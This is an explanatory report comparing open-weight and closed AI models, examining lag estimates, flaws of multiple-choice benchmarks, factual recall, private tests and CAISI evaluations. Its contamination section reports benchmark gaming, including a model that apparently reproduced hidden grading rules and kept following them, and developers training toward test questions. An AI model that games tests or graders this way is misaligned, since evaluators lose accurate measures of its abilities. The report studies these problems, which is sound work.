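The estimated lag depends as much on the choice of index as on the choice of rule, especially for older models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which analyzes Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, puts DeepSeek-V3 9.8 months behind when it came out in December 2024. Its score was level with that of Claude 3 Opus, released that March. On the ECI, as Epoch AI calculated it in October 2025, DeepSeek-V3 scored 132.3, higher than any closed model released before o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. By that measure, DeepSeek-V3 was about three and a half months behind.

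A likely reason is that the tests differ in difficulty. The version of the Intelligence Index in that analysis uses tests that are hard even for 2026 models. Models from 2023 and 2024 score low on them, so small differences in score can change which closed model an open model appears to match. According to the analysis, the order of the 2023 models is noisy. The ECI includes older and easier tests, which distinguish better between weak models.

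Changing the tests can also change the measured gap between current models. On 17 July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index and Claude Fable 5 scored 60. After Artificial Analysis changed the set of tests in September, Kimi K3 scored 44 and the newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53. The headline gap tripled in two months, from 3 points to 9, but the two versions of the index aren't comparable and the closed model had also changed. Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index instead because it keeps a common scale over time.

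Missing models can make the estimated lag too long or too short. Testers don't always score new open models promptly. Epoch AI's data for May 2026 had no ECI score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had come out a month earlier. If it was better than Kimi K2.6, the true lag was shorter than the estimate. Closed laboratories don't always release their best models, and Epoch AI and Raschka both point out that these laboratories may have reached a given score privately before any public model did. The lag would be longer if it were measured from the day a laboratory first had a capability.

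Epoch AI says its figure may also be too low because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions. CAISI, whose evaluation includes unpublished tests, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

### Has the lag shrunk since January 2025?

The analysis of the Intelligence Index provides the clearest evidence that the lag has shrunk. It covers the 23 open models that each set a new open-model record. After the peak of 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3, the lag fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. The shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026.

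The size of the fall depends on where the series starts. DeepSeek-R1 came out less than a month after DeepSeek-V3, and Raschka puts it 130 days behind, which is the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1. On his index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The fall from 130 days to 64 is much smaller than a fall from almost ten months. Llama 3.1 was already only 71 days behind in July 2024. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights were released on 1 December 2026, but it wasn't the best open model overall, so its lag is weak evidence about the trend at the frontier.

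Epoch AI's estimates went the other way, from three months to four, which it describes as a slight increase. The evidence for an increase is weak. The October 2025 estimate had a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes four. The two estimates also average different things. In October Epoch AI averaged the lag at each level of capability that open models had reached, so each level counted once, however long open models stayed there. In May it averaged the lag on every day from January onwards. Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January, had the highest open score until April, and its lag grew by a day each day during that time.

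The scale had also shifted slightly, because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores as new results come in. OpenAI's o3 had about 144 points in the October data and 147 in the May data, while GPT-5 stayed at 150. The average capability gap rose from 7 points to 8, which is less than the change in o3's score.

*Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) shows how the same company's data can support either answer. Dborin, a founder of Doubleword, published it on the firm's blog in June 2026. He fitted a straight line to the lag on the Intelligence Index, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis, he found that the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months, for the whole period. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most other measures it had grown moderately.

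A composite score lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. An open model that is very good at programming can match an older closed model's total while trailing it in other subjects. The shrinking lag on the index is therefore compatible with the steady average across tests.

Dborin didn't take the straight line seriously, and it turned out to be wrong. The line put the lag at zero on 3 December, but on that day Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind. He used a different index from the same company.

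Mozilla's growth rates lead to a similar prediction. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, open models would catch up about 11 months after September 2026. The same rates imply that open models were about a year behind in January 2025, but R1 was then about four months behind on Raschka's index. Open models may have been much further behind on long tasks than on other tests, but the mismatch is still a reason to doubt that either growth rate has been stable. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

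Other comparisons are inconclusive. A forum post, *how far do open weights trail the frontier*, redrew the chart of lags using the ECI instead of the Intelligence Index and got a noticeably different curve, without the steep drop at the end. The post suggests that the drop may come from the way Artificial Analysis combines scores. But The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a shorter lag in cyber security than in 2025.

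The lag on general indices seems to have stayed within a few months of where it was in January 2025. It may have shrunk slightly, as the flagship models on Raschka's list suggest. But the steepest falls come from a single index with an unusually high starting point, and estimates that average over many tests show little change.

### A small score gap and a lag of months

Open models look much closer to closed ones when the gap is measured in points instead of months. At the end of 2024 the best closed and open models were 0.1 points apart on MMLU, but R1, which came out the next month, was still about four months behind. As both kinds of model approach a test's maximum score, the gap in points shrinks even if the lag stays the same.

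Mozilla's publicity shows how easy it is to confuse the performance gap with the time lag. When it launched its report in July 2026, Mozilla announced that the performance gap had narrowed to 3% and that open models were "no longer playing catch-up". The updated report in September put them about four months behind. A 3% gap and a four-month lag can both be true, but open models are still catching up if they take four months to match their rivals.

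The 3% may be a percentage of an Arena rating, in which case it means very little. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla puts the lead of closed models at 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 and 0.5 points in August 2024. The lead was close to zero in February 2025 and had grown back to 3.3 points by mid-2026. The 0.5 and 3.3 look like the Arena leads of 7 and 49 rating points, which would be 0.5% and 3.3% of the leaders' ratings if those were about 1,400 and 1,500. The rating scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink these percentages and leave every predicted vote the same.

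Measuring the lag in months avoids the problem of the maximum score, but the capability gap that a given lag represents depends on how fast closed models are improving. At the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues estimate, four months of progress is about 0.18 units, slightly more than the difference between o3 and GPT-5. If closed models improved twice as fast, four months of progress would be about 0.37 units, roughly the difference between the much smaller o3-mini and GPT-5. The capability gap would then double even if open models stayed four months behind.

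## What do multiple-choice tests miss about knowledge?

A model can pick the right option by guessing, and a faulty answer key can mark a correct answer wrong. Both problems affect open and closed models alike, and they mostly make the gap between them look smaller. Two other weaknesses of these tests seem to favour open models. Some open models' scores drop more than closed models' when they have to write an answer instead of choosing one. Tests such as GPQA Diamond also depend less on recall of obscure facts, where open models are furthest behind.

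### Guessing and elimination

The correction for chance works backwards from a test score to *k*, the share of the answers that a model knew before it guessed at the rest. If *s* is the score and *M* is the number of options,

k = (s − 1/M) / (1 − 1/M)

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) uses this formula, a form of Cohen's kappa, to compare exams with different numbers of options.

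| Score | Share known, four options | Share known, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 89% |
| 70% | 60% | 67% |
| 40% | 20% | 33% |
| 25% | 0% | 17% |

An examiner gets the same result by deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer on a four-option test, or a ninth on a ten-option test. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses at the other 40. It gets about 10 of those right and 30 wrong, for a score of 70. Deducting 10 points for the wrong answers brings the score back to 60.

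Correcting for guessing multiplies every gap between models on a test by the same factor, 4/3 with four answer options and 10/9 with ten, so the order of the models stays the same. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options, GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 grows from 4.1 points to 5.5.

The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or can't rule out any of the options. A model that can always rule out two of four options, and guesses between the other two, scores 50%, and the formula credits it with knowing a third of the answers. Adding options makes a test harder only if the new ones are plausible. A model that can rule out eight of ten options also scores 50%, but the formula credits it with knowing 44% of the answers.

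### Answering without seeing the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, showed four open models only the answer options from three benchmarks, including MMLU, without the questions. In eleven of the twelve pairings of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most common correct letter. The largest margin was on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where Llama 2 scored 58.5%, about 33 points above that baseline.

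Memorisation doesn't fully explain the models' test scores. The researchers left the answer options blank or printed the right answer four times, so that a model could beat chance only by remembering the correct letter, and the models hardly ever did. The researchers also had the models judge each option separately. Those judgements didn't fully explain the scores either, which suggests that the models were comparing the options with one another. For example, if three options are odd numbers and the fourth is even, the even one stands out.

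Answering correctly without seeing the question is sometimes closer to knowledge than to cheating. The researchers gave Llama 2 only the answer options from a science test and told it to guess the missing question, then answer it. In 43 cases, it picked the right option and its question made sense with the options. In 42% of those cases, its question meant the same as the original.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. On questions it hadn't trained on, it scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%. Corrected for chance, those scores are 19% and 34%. MMLU-Pro's options therefore reveal more about the right answer than MMLU's do, even though the extra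 options were meant to make guessing harder. Chandak and colleagues think this is because a language model wrote the additional wrong answers, which a trained model can learn to tell from the right ones.

Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% from the options alone, and a model that can see the question may not use clues in the options at all. These results therefore don't show that a third of a leading model's score on MMLU-Pro is spurious. The shortcut would help most when a developer trains a model heavily on similar questions. The UK AI Security Institute suspects that developers behind the frontier tune more to well-known tests. If so, open models may gain more from the shortcut, but neither study compared how much open and closed models rely on it.

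### Faulty questions and answer keys

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each of the test's 57 subjects, and the estimate is weighted by subject size. Some questions had no right option or more than one, and others referred to an equation or passage that the test didn't include.

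Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 of the 100 questions. The official answer was wrong in 33 of them, and another 14 were unclear. One official answer was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Many of the affected questions were easy, so the researchers suspect that someone introduced the mistakes when extracting the questions from a textbook.

Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on the full set of virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the sound questions alone. The original scores made the models look mediocre at virology, mostly because of faulty questions.

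The changes in ranking are less impressive than they look. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, rose from 16th place to a tie for first with another open model and two closed ones. But only 43 sound questions remained, so each was worth more than two percentage points, and Llama 3.1 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a single question. The faulty questions had made good models look alike, and there is no sign that they systematically helped open or closed models.

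In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. A model that reasons correctly should choose a different answer when the answer key is wrong, so Gema and colleagues take this as possible evidence that the models had memorised the answers.

### Replacing the right answer

To separate knowing an answer from recognising a familiar one, Sánchez Salido and colleagues replaced the right option in each question with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. If a question asks for the capital of France and Paris isn't listed, someone who knows the capital can see that it's missing and still answer correctly, while someone who picks whichever option seems most closely connected with France will probably choose another French city.

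The researchers tested open and closed models on 13,346 MMLU questions. On average, the models lost 57% of their original score.

| Model | Kind | Original MMLU score | Score with the right option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Closed | 89% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 86% | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Closed | 81% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Open | 78% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Open | 72% | 60% |
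| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | 66% | 9% |

The gap between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B grows from 3 points to 21, which on its own would suggest that ordinary multiple choice makes open models look better than they are. But DeepSeek-R1-70B, also an open model, goes from 14 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 20 points ahead, which would suggest the opposite. Models that reason at length before answering mostly held up best, whether open or closed.

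The drop also reflects more than memorisation. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it must have been avoiding the new option, "None of the above". That option is usually wrong in real exams, and the researchers think models learned this from their training text. A model that avoids it could have the relevant knowledge and still get the question wrong. Scores fell a little less, by 50% on average, on a Spanish university-entrance exam whose questions had never been public. The researchers see this as a sign that some of the MMLU questions were in the models' training data.

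### Choosing an answer and writing one

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to tell the right answer from a few wrong ones. Most people who use a language model give it no options, so it has to produce the answer itself. Chandak and colleagues propose testing this with a method called answer matching. The model sees only the question and writes an answer, and a second model decides whether it means the same as the official one.

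The researchers first tried answer matching on difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check written answers exactly. They measured how well each test format agreed with the program's results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Multiple choice scored only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had chosen the right option but couldn't produce the answer on its own. Answer matching scored 0.97, even with a very small model as the grader.

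People graded the written answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond questions by hand. The researchers kept only questions that make sense without options and have a single right answer, including 126 from GPQA Diamond. On those questions, scores fell by more than 20% when the models had to write their answers, and the best model got 60%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 60% is weak evidence of what today's frontier models can do. But the drop shows that models can seem close to mastering a multiple-choice test and still have plenty of room to improve when they must write the answers.

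The ranking of the 17 models changed too. The open models R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and two other open models, Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft's WizardLM 2, fell on GPQA Diamond. Closed models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. The researchers suggest they rose because companies tune such models for conversation, where nobody supplies a list of options.

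Of the studies of test format, this one offers the best evidence that multiple choice makes open models look better than they are. The evidence is limited, because the closed models that rose were small and cheap and several of the open models that fell were already well behind the frontier. R1-Distill Llama 70B also appears to be the model that Sánchez Salido and colleagues call DeepSeek-R1-70B. That model held up best when they replaced the right option, so a model can evidently be good at rejecting wrong answers but less good at producing right ones.

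### How tests of recall count mistakes

Two benchmarks test how many facts a model can recall without answer options or a web search. SimpleQA Verified is based on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). The original had some wrong answers in its key and many near-duplicate questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) describes how Google cut it to 1,000 cleaner questions, most of which ask for a date, a person, a number or a place.

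*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 6,000 questions on 42 professional and academic topics. A program generated the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. For one question, a model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, and 25 counts as only partly correct.

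Without options to choose from, a blind guess is almost worthless, but a model can still make up a plausible answer. The two benchmarks treat such mistakes differently. Suppose a model gets *c* of *n* questions right and *i* wrong, and declines the rest. Google's score for SimpleQA Verified is the harmonic mean of two proportions, the share of all questions that the model gets right and the share of its attempts that are right:

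F1 = 2c / (n + c + i)

The main score on AA-Omniscience, the Omniscience Index, takes away a full point for every wrong answer:

Index = 100 × (c − i) / n

The choice of score can reverse the order of two models, as in this invented example with 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | F1 | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that always answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 20 |
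| Model that often declines | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 62.5% | 40 |

Plain accuracy always rewards guessing. Under F1, a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, so a model with an F1 of 60% should guess when it is more than 30% sure. On the Omniscience Index, it should guess only when it is more than 50% sure.

Models differ widely in how readily they decline to answer. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions in Epoch's runs of the test, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Plain accuracy would have made Haiku seem to know far less than it did. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has therefore told every model, "This is a guessing game, not a test", and asked for its best guess. The average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Scores before and after the change aren't comparable,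 but the new ones are a purer measure of recall.

The Omniscience Index combines recall and caution in one score. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of 37. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, and answered 36% of questions correctly, while Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered 39% correctly but made more mistakes. Accuracy is better for comparing what open and closed models know, although it still penalises models for declining questions, which the AA-Omniscience instructions tell them to do unless they are confident.

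### The gap in factual recall

Open models trail closed ones by many more percentage points on these tests than on GPQA Diamond. In DeepSeek's own comparison, V4 Pro's gap to Gemini 3.1 Pro was about four times as wide on SimpleQA Verified as on GPQA Diamond. The way the questions were selected probably doesn't explain this. Their creators picked questions that were hard for GPT-4, and later ones that were also hard for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All four are closed models, so if the selection favoured either kind of model, it should have favoured open ones.

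AA-Omniscience shows a similar pattern. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, according to Artificial Analysis. Kimi K2.6, then one of the strongest open models, scored 33%. Kimi K3 reached 46% in July, cutting GPT-5.5's lead from 24 points to 11 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On GPQA Diamond, Kimi K3 was level with GPT-5.5 by Moonshot AI's figures, but two points behind if CAISI's score for GPT-5.5 is right.

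Part of the difference comes from the scoring scale, and in odds the contrast is smaller:

| Closed and open model | Test of recall | Ratio of odds on it | Ratio of odds on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro | SimpleQA Verified | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 | AA-Omniscience | 1.6 | 1.0 to 1.5 |

The open models are still further behind on recall than on GPQA Diamond, but only moderately, and the GPQA Diamond ratios are too rough to say how much further.

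The free-answer format doesn't seem to be the cause. About three-quarters of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam also have no answer options, yet the ratio of odds between Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on that test was only 1.3. The two recall tests differ in that they ask for isolated facts, such as the date of an obscure election. A model can't work these out by reasoning, as it often can with a physics problem.

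Measured in months, open models may lag further behind on recall than on general indices. AI Stats, a collection of developers' own figures, lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at about 62% on the original SimpleQA in February 2025. Fourteen months later, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 57.9% on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned version of the test. The two versions seem about equally hard, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54% on the original, according to Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, and 55.6% on the cleaned version, according to LLM Stats' *SimpleQA Verified*. If so, DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than a year behind GPT-4.5 in this kind of recall. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different testers and were scored under different rules.

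Open models are improving quickly, though. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 28% on the original SimpleQA, according to Wizwand's February 2026 list. Two months later, V4 Pro scored about twice that on the cleaned version.

Frontier models have also improved. In autumn 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 68%. That version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so Kimi K3 would probably score lower on it than its earlier 46%. The gap between the two models is therefore probably more than 22 points, although Fable 5.1 is also newer. Memorised questions probably don't distort these scores much, because results on the published and unpublished questions were almost identical across 86 models.

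### Recall and model size

A language model has to store what it knows in its parameters. A method of reasoning can help with thousands of questions, but an isolated fact usually helps with only one or two, so a model needs more capacity to store more facts. That would explain why larger models tend to recall more facts.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Kimi K2.6 has one trillion. Out of every 100 AA-Omniscience questions, K3 got 46 right and about 28 wrong, while K2.6 got 33 right and about 26 wrong. Although K3 gave only slightly more wrong answers, Artificial Analysis reports that its "hallucination rate" was 51%, up from 39% for K2.6. That rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers that aren't fully correct, and it rose mainly because K3 got more questions right, which made the divisor smaller.

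Moonshot AI may also have changed the training data and methods between the two models, so size may not explain all of the improvement. There is less evidence on closed models because companies rarely disclose how large they are. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that size might explain Grok 4's top accuracy at the time, after Elon Musk said the model had three trillion parameters.

The gap is less likely to come from a lack of access to the facts, at least for general knowledge. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes another test of recall, in which Wikipedia supports every answer. Any developer can train on Wikipedia, so a model that fails such a question was probably trained on the fact but did not retain it.

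If size matters this much, the open models that ordinary people can run at home will be the weakest at recall. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b is small by current standards. In late 2025 it did well on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which included MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. But its accuracy on AA-Omniscience was close to Claude 4.5 Haiku's 16%, while the best models got 39%. A user who saw only its score on the general index would have had little reason to expect that it could recall so few facts.

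Web search can supply many of the missing facts, so weak recall may matter less in practice than these scores suggest. Jackson and colleagues reply that a model needs some knowledge to search well. For instance, a model that doesn't recognise an acronym may search for the wrong thing.

### The case for multiple choice

Frederick J. Kelly introduced the multiple-choice exam in 1916 as a quick and objective alternative to grading essays. AI developers use it for the same reasons. A simple program can mark the answers, and laboratories that run the same test don't have to work out among themselves which answers are correct.

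Cost is no longer a strong reason to use multiple-choice tests. Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching costs no more, even with a large model as the grader. Models tend to write longer responses when they are given answer options, because they first try to solve the problem and then start again if their answer isn't listed. Generating that extra text can cost more than grading with a model.

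A better argument for multiple-choice tests is that their scoring is objective. A model that grades written answers can make mistakes, and a developer might learn to exploit it, perhaps by training its own model to give vague answers or several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues didn't test for such tricks, and they recommend reporting multiple-choice scores alongside written ones for now. Many existing questions also don't work without their options. Removing these cut the researchers' question sets by more than half and raised the share of science and mathematics questions.

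Defenders can also point out that a flawed test may still rank models correctly. The single capability score that Ho and colleagues give each model accounts for most of the variation in benchmark results, so models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Balepur and colleagues would also keep multiple choice, but they recommend publishing each test's options-only score so that readers can see how much of a result might come from shortcuts.

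However, the models in that analysis range from very weak to very strong, and almost any reasonable test can separate them. The best open and closed models are much closer together. Jackson and colleagues found that among leading models, a high score on the Intelligence Index doesn't reliably predict good factual recall. A multiple-choice score can therefore show whether a model is roughly at the frontier without reliably showing which of two frontier models knows more.

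## Do open models do as well on unseen and longer tasks?

Open models usually fall further behind closed ones on private tests, whose questions developers haven't seen. In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, they were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. They also do worse than closed models on some long tasks, such as rewriting a whole program in another language. Some of the widest gaps are on tests that are both private and long, so it is hard to tell which property causes them. The evidence suggests that unfamiliar questions matter more than length. But on one large test of multi-step tasks, half of them private, the best open model came within seven points of the best closed one.

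### A longer lag on private tests

WeirdML is a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. A model writes a program for each problem and gets five attempts, with the best one counting. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that no open model had matched o1 on these problems eleven months after o1-preview came out. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 took 130 days to reach o1-preview's level on the index that Raschka used.

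WeirdML's developers later extended the comparison to 17 benchmarks. Nine were public, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The eight private ones included WeirdML itself, METR's timed tasks, the ARC-AGI puzzles and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Each of the roughly 110 data points is the number of months between when a closed model first reached a certain score on a test and when an open model first did.

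The lag was four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten months on the private ones. In both groups it was shortest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. The two groups have no tests in common, so the shared trend is some evidence that the lag really is growing, although the general indices show little sign of this.

Length can't explain most of the difference between the two groups. METR's tasks can take a person hours, but a model can answer an ARC-AGI puzzle or a FrontierMath problem without a long series of actions, and two of the public tests involve practical programming. Subject matter is harder to rule out. The lag was longest on tests of reasoning, but all three of those tests were private. Open models may be weak at that kind of reasoning whether or not they have seen the questions.

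Choosing the data points also required judgement. Testers hadn't run every model on every benchmark, so the first open model recorded as reaching a score may not have been the first to reach it. Claude Opus 4.7 decided whether it plausibly was, and the researchers overruled it in several cases, each time to include more data. They published the data and code, so others can check the choices.

The lag on private tests may also look too long because of how the models are run. To keep their questions secret, some testers avoid Chinese developers' own services and use other hosting companies that promise not to store data. A host can set up a model badly without anyone noticing, and the model then scores lower than it should. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) found that changing how long a model could think before answering often changed its odds of success by a factor of about 1.8 to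 2.5, as much as the difference between neighbouring model families. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, did far worse with thinking switched off.

Closed developers have also had some access to supposedly private tests. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and anyone who tests a closed model on ARC-AGI has to send the puzzles to the model developer's servers. If that exposure raised closed models' scores, open models' true lag is shorter than the measured one.

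WeirdML's developers suspect that open models' lag is even longer on real work. AI labs train their models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain, even when they haven't seen the questions, and large closed labs can learn from the problems of more paying customers. WeirdML's developers call this speculation, and their data don't test it.

### How a test gets into training

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. It often happens by accident, because developers train on large parts of the web, where people post benchmark questions. Because a model is trained to predict each next word in this text, it can answer a question from memory if the question and its answer appear there many times.

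A developer can also train towards a test without using its questions. It might generate thousands of similar problems, reward the model for solving them and tune it to the expected answer format. The model may gain real skill, but the skill can be narrower than its score suggests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this kind of training "benchmaxxing" and reserves "benchleaking" for cases where the model trains on the test questions themselves.

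Researchers can look for either problem by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) applied this method to GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, with a fresh set called GSM1k. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) expresses the result as an inflation gap for each model:

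inflation = score on the public test − score on a matched unseen test

The public and unseen tests must be equally hard, or a difference in difficulty can look like contamination. The strongest version of this comparison uses a "private mirror", a test made by repeating the original procedure for collecting tasks and never releasing the new ones. In one comparison of 20 models, some scored up to 16 points higher on public questions than on matching unseen ones.

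Closed models' training data can contain test questions too. Contamination therefore hides part of their lead only if it helps open models more:

lead on unseen test = lead on public test + open model's inflation − closed model's inflation

Suppose a closed model leads by 2 points on a public test. If the open model's score is inflated by 8 points and the closed model's by 3, the lead on unseen questions is 7 points. If both are inflated by 8, the lead is still 2 points.

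A small amount of contaminated training data can raise benchmark scores substantially. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a small open model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six complete benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% when trained on 15,000 clean examples instead. On GPQA Diamond, it even beat a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

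Training on benchmark questions can also raise scores on other tests. *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately included such questions in the training of some of its French and English models. Their scores rose on several benchmarks that had been left out, by up to 17 points on one of them. Models may learn useful facts from practice questions or just exam technique, and a higher score doesn't show which.

The best direct evidence of contamination comes from base models, which developers have not yet tuned to act as assistants. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, researchers gave four open base models some solved examples and a new question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with the official answers.

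Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 34.6% of the main GPQA set this way and 6.9% of MMLU. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none of GPQA and less than 0.1% of MMLU. When the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell only from 78.0 to 76.5.

The adjustment penalizes ERNIE for some questions it could probably have solved without having seen them. It can also miss contamination, because a model can remember an answer without reciting the whole question. But the contrast with DeepSeek shows that some open models are more contaminated than others. If DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained on similar data to the smaller DeepSeek model, leaked knowledge questions probably don't explain V4 Pro's high scores.

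Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that Raschka found 93 days behind in December 2026, shows more worrying signs. It solved 83.8% of 89 programming tasks in their original form, but 68.0% after testers changed the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also seemed to reproduce grading rules that it had never received. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't specify vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. Music textbooks give typical vocal ranges, so this case alone is weak evidence. But during normal work, the model stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. In an earlier audit, Kimi K3.1 also kept following such rules after testers edited the task to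 contradict them.

The researchers didn't run these checks on closed models. Some of the drop in scores on altered tasks may have occurred because the new versions were harder, and closed models' scores might have dropped as much. The results are good evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores on familiar programming tests are too high, but they don't show how much those tests understate the gap between open and closed models.

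### CAISI's held-out tests

DeepSeek V4 Pro looks much closer to the frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose than on those CAISI chose. It was about level with two-month-old models (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) on DeepSeek's tests, but with an eight-month-old model (GPT-5) on CAISI's.

CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. Two of them were held out, meaning their questions weren't public: a semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which test abstract reasoning, and PortBench, which CAISI built itself. The mix of tests strongly affects the estimated lag. CAISI weights five subject areas equally, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only test it lists under abstract reasoning, so that one test may account for as much as a fifth of the overall result.

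In PortBench, a model receives a working command-line program, which users operate by typing commands, and has to rewrite it in another programming language. CAISI then runs hidden tests on the new version, and the score is the highest percentage of those tests that it passes. The model has to plan, write code, run it and correct its own mistakes. Tasks like this, which a model carries out over many steps with tools, are called agentic.

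CAISI's table shows that GLM-5.2's performance relative to Mythos Preview varies considerably from test to test. Mythos Preview is a closed model that Anthropic had not released to the general public.

| Test | Access and type | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Public, short answers | 91.4% | 92.9% | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience | Public, short answers | 74.5% | 83.0% | 8.5 |
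| SWE-bench Verified | Public, agentic programming | 75.3% | 89.6% | 14.3 |
| PortBench | Private, agentic programming | 41.7% | 80.1% | 38.4 |

The gap on PortBench is too large to be due to chance. Its 95% interval is about 28 to 49 points if the errors in the two scores are independent. GPT-5.5, which was available to the public, scored 78.0%, so the gap doesn't depend on using a restricted model for comparison. Z.ai described the programming ability of its model GLM-5.2 as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored well below even the older Opus 4.6, which got 60% in CAISI's previous evaluation.

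Across all its tests, CAISI put GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag was longer, at eight months, but its results included ARC-AGI-2, on which it did badly, and GLM-5.2's did not. The shorter lag is therefore weak evidence that open models were catching up.

CAISI, which is part of the US Department of Commerce, has an institutional interest in these comparisons. The government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and when it published its first results on DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they made clear that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that the gap is steady on Artificial Analysis's index but widening in CAISI's results.

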